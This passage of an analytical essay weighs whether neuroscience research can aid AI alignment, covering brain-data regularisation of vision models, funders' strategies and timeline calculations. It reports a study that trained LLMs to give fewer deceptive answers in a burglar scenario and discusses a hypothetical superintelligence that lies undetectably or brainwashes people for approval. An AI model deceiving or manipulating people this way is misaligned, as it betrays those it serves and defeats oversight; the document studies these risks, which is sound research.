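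Experiments on existing networks test the objection more directly, and the best results come from vision. Tiny changes to an image can make an artificial network misread it, while animals are much harder to fool. Li, Brendel and colleagues, in *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (2019), showed natural images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They used the recordings to estimate, for millions of pairs of images, how similar the mouse brain's responses to the two images would be. They then trained an image classifier with a penalty for departing from those similarities. It did as well as an ordinary classifier on clean images, and better on noisy images and against deliberate attacks.

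Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) used published findings about the monkey visual cortex to build a fixed first stage for image classifiers. These classifiers beat the ordinary versions by 18% on a combined test of adversarial attacks and damaged images.

Both teams used findings about the brain to improve networks that learn quite differently from a brain. This contradicts the objection's third premise, that a finding helps only when the AI shares the mechanism. But a later study made the benefit look less impressive. In 2023 Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that classifiers trained to match brain data had come to rely more on the coarse features of an image and less on fine detail. Blurring the images first also gave some protection, so although the brain data had pointed to something useful, engineers could get part of the benefit without recording from any animals.

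The equivalent experiment on language and morality was less successful. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), Karpov, Cho and colleagues trained three small transformers on brain scans of people reading moral scenarios, on a set of human moral judgements, or on both. The training did not significantly increase how closely activity inside the models matched the scans. The models were tiny by current standards and brain scans are blurry, so better recordings might change the result. For now, the experiment doesn't support the idea that brain data can teach an LLM human values.

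AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, based a training method for LLMs on the finding that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own experiences and to other people's, and that unusually altruistic people show more of this overlap. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues gave LLMs pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model and one about somebody else, and trained the models to process the two more alike. They then asked each model whether it would send a burglar to the room with a valuable object or the room with a cheap one, and counted recommending the room with the cheap object as deception.

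| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

The training used no brain data, so neuroscience contributed only an analogy. The burglar scenario is also an odd test of honesty, since many decent people would lie to a burglar. These figures come from one kind of short written scenario, so they are weak evidence about how a capable agent would behave if it had something to gain from a long deception. Still, researchers applied an idea from neuroscience to a transformer without a new connectome or a new type of AI.

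### Human instincts in a brain-like AGI

If Byrnes is right and someone builds an AGI that learns as the brain does, the transfer objection would lose its first two premises, but his plan to borrow human social instincts would still have to work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he returns to his worry that these instincts work only under human conditions, which an AGI would not share. He expects an AGI to go from a blank start to adult ability in perhaps a couple of weeks. It might learn about people mainly from videos and conversation, and soon afterwards it could be far more powerful than all of them.

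Byrnes works through the problem of power in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist starts by noting that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught is practically impossible, so that picture would never come to mind. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into giving it. On this view, the wish for approval keeps people honest only because they live among others with similar power.

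The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest when nobody will ever check, and that some care how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years, as a ruler who stayed sane. But Lee is one contestable case, and even he needed other people's cooperation in a way that a superintelligence might not. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers produce them in the right way.

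He thinks rewarding an AGI for the approval of honest people probably isn't the right way to make it honest, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to start with an AGI that hates being confused and loves to understand things, and to let that grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He believes something like this happened to him and admits this may be why he likes the idea. He also calls the mechanism convoluted and is unsure how it works in people.

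An AGI would also have to apply its instincts to the right beings. Byrnes thinks that people use innate detectors for faces, voices and touch to pick out whom to care about, and that this method can include too few beings or too many. An AGI might care about humans as little as most humans care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Developers could replace the innate detectors with ordinary face and speech recognition, so this looks more like an engineering problem than a gap in neuroscience.

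Marblestone doubts whether the brain's way of steering itself would carry over to a superintelligence, a concern close to Byrnes's worry about power. More brain data would only partly resolve it. A complete map of the hypothalamus might show whether pride in honesty depends on occasional contact with people who could find out about a lie, and Byrnes hopes that any such dependence is a setting developers could change. But no human has ever had a superintelligence's power over everyone else, so no brain that scientists could map would show how the instincts behave in someone with that much power.

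## How Amaranth, Astera and Foresight justified the bet

Three funders backed brain research as a contribution to AI safety while these questions were still open. The Amaranth Foundation argued that the work would be worthwhile even if AI safety gained little. The Astera Institute thinks AI research has concentrated too heavily on transformers. The Foresight Institute wanted to speed up brain emulation because it thought AGI might come soon. They published most of their reasons in announcements and calls for proposals, which are meant to attract staff and applicants and don't estimate the chance of success.

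### Amaranth and the "default good"

Amaranth funds research on longevity and neuroscience, and it published the 2024 roadmap. The lead author, Patrick Mineault, describes himself in his Devcon profile as a NeuroAI researcher at the foundation. The roadmap sets out priorities for funders in general. It does not record Amaranth's own grants or show how the foundation weighs AI safety against its other aims.

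Mineault and his co-authors warned that the chance to influence AI development would probably not last long, so they wanted funders to pay for better tools, larger datasets and access to as much computing power as leading AI models use. They were more tentative about transfer, and asked for better theories of when brain-inspired methods make AI safer and when the robustness in brain data carries over to an AI model. In effect, they were asking for research into whether the transfer objection is right.

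They also gave a reason that would hold even if both objections were right. The same tools and data should help scientists understand the brain, make experiments cheaper and perhaps lead to treatments for neurological conditions. They called this a "default good" scenario, because other fields would benefit greatly even if AI safety gained much less than they hoped.

Suppose the research has a probability *q* of producing a safety benefit worth *S*, and also produces a benefit *D* for medicine and neuroscience whatever happens in AI. Its expected value is *qS* + *D*, so if *D* is large, the research can be well worth funding even when *q* is close to zero. But someone choosing between alignment projects wants the most *qS* for the money, regardless of *D*. This default good is therefore a reason to fund neuroscience as science, but not to prioritize it for alignment.

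Amaranth may have made this choice because it already funds neuroscience, though this is an inference. Such a foundation gives up little by directing some of that money towards problems that might matter for AI, much less than a funder that would otherwise support safety work on LLMs.

The default good, *D*, also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives early and goes well, it could do much of the neuroscience itself, so today's research would bring treatments forward by only a few years. If AGI goes badly, the treatments may never reach anyone. Most of *D* therefore comes from scenarios where AGI takes a long time, which are also those where slow research could help with safety.

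Mineault returned to the problem of speed in *Building AI Neuroscience*, published on Amaranth's blog in June 2026. He proposes AI agents that would read the literature, form hypotheses, analyse data and design experiments. Because experiments on brains are expensive, he wants the agents to do as much as possible with digital twins and atlases, which are datasets broad enough to be used for questions their makers never thought of. He cites a 2026 system that already matches the best methods for predicting neural activity.

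If this works, progress in AI would speed up neuroscience too. That answers the timeline objection better than money alone, although the work on real animals would stay slow. Mineault also expects that giving the agents specialised neuroscience skills will take more data and software engineering than one lab can manage. His post opens with the hope of treating neurodegenerative disorders and understanding human intelligence, so it adds more to the case for the default good than to the case for alignment.

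### Astera's ten-year plan

Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, founded Astera in 2020 with the biologist Seemay Chou. Astera has supported Byrnes since August 2022, according to his *My AGI safety research* (2025). He is one of its Fellows, whom it typically supports for several years and leaves as free as possible to pursue their own projects, according to Astera Institute's *Astera Foundation*. *Astera Foundation* does not list the amounts.

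Astera later committed far more than one researcher's salary. In December 2025 it pledged more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Tsao's team will record from many neurons at once and look for basic elements that the brain combines into perceptions and thoughts. It will then test the theory by writing patterns of activity into the brain to see whether they produce the predicted experience. Astera Institute's *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (2025) lists three benefits: new ways to build and steer AI, an understanding of consciousness, and treatments for conditions such as blindness. The last two could make the programme worthwhile even if it does not help with AI.

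Two months later it committed over $1 billion, also over a decade, to AGI research under Dileep George, who came from Google DeepMind. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) expects transformers to keep producing remarkable results. But he objects that companies are putting nearly all their effort into one approach and could get stuck improving it while a better one goes unexplored. He thinks the brain's principles could help AI plan further ahead and learn continuously and from fewer examples, and could make it "more naturally aligned" with how people think.

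The case for trying something besides transformers is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the brain is the best alternative. Other alternatives also attract money. Forbes's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026) mentions that Yann LeCun's new company raised $1 billion to develop AI with an internal model of the world.

Astera's plan deals with the transfer objection more directly than the roadmap does. George's team intends to build a new kind of AI using what Tsao's team finds, so the findings would have to work in that system rather than in a transformer. The new system might not matter, however, if transformers reach AGI first.

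McCaleb and George both doubt that scaling transformers will produce AGI, according to Forbes. McCaleb thinks transformers can make predictions but lack planning, decision-making and motivation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees that the field needs to start over, and expects AGI to take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Ideas from neuroscience could be among them, but they would add to what OpenAI already does.

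A ten-year plan is easier to justify if McCaleb is right, though he does not quite make that argument in his published reasons. In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) wrote that they chose their fields partly because the work involves long timelines, which they think public funders and private investors handle badly. They also wrote that AI is carrying civilisation towards an "event horizon" and called for "many shots on goal". They did not explain how a programme lasting until the mid-2030s would help if AGI arrived in 2028. The plan makes sense as a hedge in case transformers fall short, but outsiders cannot tell whether $1.6 billion is a sensible amount without knowing how likely McCaleb thinks that is.

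### Could Astera make the problem worse?

McCaleb argues that an AI that works like a brain would be safer because people would have a better chance of understanding it than one that works like an alien piece of mathematics. A brain-like AI would at least be easier to study than a brain. But an AI that learns like a human won't necessarily have human-like motives, which in Byrnes's theory come from the steering subsystem.

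Astera Institute's *Neuro-AI* describes research on how an agent adapts to a changing environment, how it works out which of its actions earned a reward, and how planning arises. These questions are mostly about what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. Answering them would make AI more capable but would not by itself make it care about people.

Byrnes's main fear is that somebody will work out the brain's learning algorithm before anyone knows how to align a system that uses it. In *My AGI safety research* he pictures the developers of such a system finding a slot in their code labelled "reward function" and not knowing what to put in it. He hopes they will look in the research literature, and he is trying to make sure it contains an answer. George's team could be those developers, so Astera may be funding both the algorithm Byrnes fears and his attempt to make it safe.

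Astera also openly releases everything it funds. McCaleb argues that AGI research will progress better if many people work on it than if a few keep their insights secret. Openness would also let safety researchers study a new algorithm early. But if Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a brain-like AGI, publishing the algorithm would make it usable by almost anyone, including people with no interest in safety. It could spread within days, long before researchers finish safety work that might take years.

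One reply to this worry is that somebody will discover the algorithm eventually, as Byrnes expects, so Astera might change the date only a little. Another is that it might be better for a developer that takes safety seriously to get there first, though much of that advantage disappears once the results are public. Astera Institute's *Neuro & AGI* does acknowledge a real risk that AI "could destroy what humans care about" and lists AI safety as a third effort beside neuroscience and Neuro-AI. A policy of holding back results that look dangerous would do more to address the worry than a general commitment to safety.

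The roadmap observed that NeuroAI had mostly tried to make AI more capable, and recommended that funders prefer work that might improve safety without greatly increasing capabilities. Byrnes writes that practically everyone working on safe AGI, himself included, thinks many of the others' projects would make matters worse if they succeeded. He does not single out Astera.

### Foresight's bet on short timelines

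Foresight, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, started its AI safety grants in August 2023 "in light of the potential for shorter AGI timelines". Sceptics cite the same possibility as a reason not to fund neuroscience. Foresight reasoned that if unaligned AGI might come soon, speeding up brain emulation could produce software minds based on human brains before AGI arrived. It hoped that these minds would be aligned with people simply because of their human origin.

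The first ten grants totaled $440,000 across three areas, including neurotechnology. In an appeal for more money, Foresight Institute admitted that the three areas might have little effect on AI safety even if the projects succeeded. It also invited proposals for research into why an area might be a poor choice.

The programme's budget grew until 2025 and then shrank, and the wording changed almost every year. The totals below cover all of its areas, so neurotechnology received only part of the money.

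| Period | Total budget | How Foresight described the brain work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 million to $1.2 million a year planned | Emulation as "human-aligned software intelligence" |
| 2024 | $1.5 million awarded | Emulations as "interpretable alternatives to AGI" |
| 2025 | $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year | Neurotechnology "to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI" |
| Early 2026 | About $3 million a year | Improving "humanity's defensive position as AI advances" |
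| Autumn 2026 | No total given; typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 | Part of "the work a good AI transition makes possible" |

The 2024 figure comes from Foresight Institute's *November 2024 newsletter* (2024), which also added brain-computer interfaces to improve human thinking. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) made human capability the main theme. It excluded general alignment research, on the grounds that many other funders already paid for it. On this view, neurotechnology would help people keep up with AI or work closely with it, whether or not anyone managed to align it.

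The 2025 call also favoured projects that could show concrete results within one to three years. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* preferred practical approaches over "costly long-term research", in particular "lo-fi" emulation. Lo-fi emulation means training a model to predict what an animal or person will do from recordings of its behaviour and brain activity, without copying the brain's structure. One early suggestion was to train a model of a mouse on video of its whole life.

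Lo-fi emulation is a sensible response to the timeline objection, since nobody could map and simulate a human brain in three years. But it weakens the original argument for safety, because a model trained to imitate behaviour may lack the mechanisms that a detailed emulation would copy, and may fail in situations its data did not cover, as critics fear LLMs will.

The projects vary in how soon they could help. Those that Foresight Institute has described include an attempt to measure how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs, silicon particles that would let microscopes see deeper into living brains, and a review of whether brain-computer interfaces could help people oversee AGI within five years. Foresight also funded work on self-other overlap, the idea that AE Studio tested on LLMs. That project could quickly produce a result on existing AI. The worm project could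 meet its milestones within three years and still be decades from a human emulation, so a rule about milestones doesn't ensure that the safety benefit arrives in time.

In November 2025 Foresight began to favour projects that use AI as their main tool, as it announced in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. By early 2026, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* listed seven areas, including longevity and nanotechnology. Foresight's autumn call then placed emulation with the science that becomes possible if the arrival of advanced AI goes well. Yet the detailed description, *AI-first science*, still presents emulation as a "promising alternative to misaligned AI" that could compete with AGI. To serve as that alternative, emulation would have to be ready before things go wrong, but it could come after advanced AI if it is a benefit of AI that behaves well. Foresight does not explain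 in these calls which of the two it now expects.

### What other safety funders chose

Other funders have directed their calls more towards the AI that companies already build. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, titled one round of alignment grants *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Deep learning is the family of methods that includes transformers, so a project to fine-tune an LLM on brain data would fit that call much better than a project to map the hypothalamus.

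The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from leading AI developers and philanthropies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists among the fund's aims the responsible development of frontier models (the most advanced ones) and independent tests of their abilities and safety. A fund focused on existing models has reason to leave out most neuroscience without judging that neuroscience could never help.

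Astera's argument about neglect also depends on the comparison. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute announced a global fund of over £15 million for alignment research (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Together with the AI Safety Fund, that is roughly $30 million, about a fiftieth of Astera's two pledges. Brain-inspired AI may be neglected compared with transformers, but Astera's programme is much larger than these alignment funds. Research like Byrnes's, on how to make a brain-like system safe, has a better claim to be neglected.

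### Why the two objections should not be multiplied

A simple calculation shows how a bet like this could be reasonable, and how much that depends on timelines. The numbers are illustrative, and none of the funders has endorsed them. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that AGI comes late, and that the research is certain to be ready if it does. Suppose also that, whether AGI comes early or late, the chance that the research transfers to AI is independent of whether it is ready.

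| | AGI comes late | AGI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the research is ready | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the findings transfer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of both | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.15 | 0.007 |

The total chance of useful results is 0.15 + 0.007 = 0.157. A critic who multiplies the overall chance that the research is ready (0.37) by the overall chance that it transfers (0.22) would get only 0.081, about half the correct figure.

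The two objections tend to succeed or fail together. If AGI arrives late, it is probably because LLMs fell short, so the research would tend to have both more time and a better chance of transferring. The shortcut of multiplying the overall chances fails because it assumes that when AGI arrives is unrelated to what kind of AGI it is.

This correction strengthens the funders' case, but the total still depends heavily on the chance that AGI arrives late. If that chance is *p*, the total is 0.01 + 0.49*p*, so lowering *p* from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts it from 0.157 to 0.059. Foresight's preference for quick projects can offset only some of that drop. If those projects raised the chance of being ready in the early case from 0.1 to 0.5, the total with *p* at 0.3 would rise only to 0.185, because the findings would still probably not transfer.

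Even a good chance of success would not make neuroscience a priority over other safety work. A hypothetical LLM safety project, equally expensive, might have a 0.3 chance of producing equally useful results if AGI comes early and a 0.1 chance if it comes late. When *p* is 0.3, its overall chance is 0.24, which is higher than that of the neuroscience. The neuroscience comes out ahead only if *p* is above about 0.42. A funder with enough money might still support both, since the first few projects in a neglected area may be worth more than another project in a crowded one.

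The example also leaves out the possibility that the research affects how soon AGI arrives. If Astera's work led to an early, brain-like AGI instead of a late one, the findings might still have a 0.5 chance of transferring, but the safety research would have only a 0.1 chance of being ready. The chance of useful results would then fall from 0.5 to 0.05.
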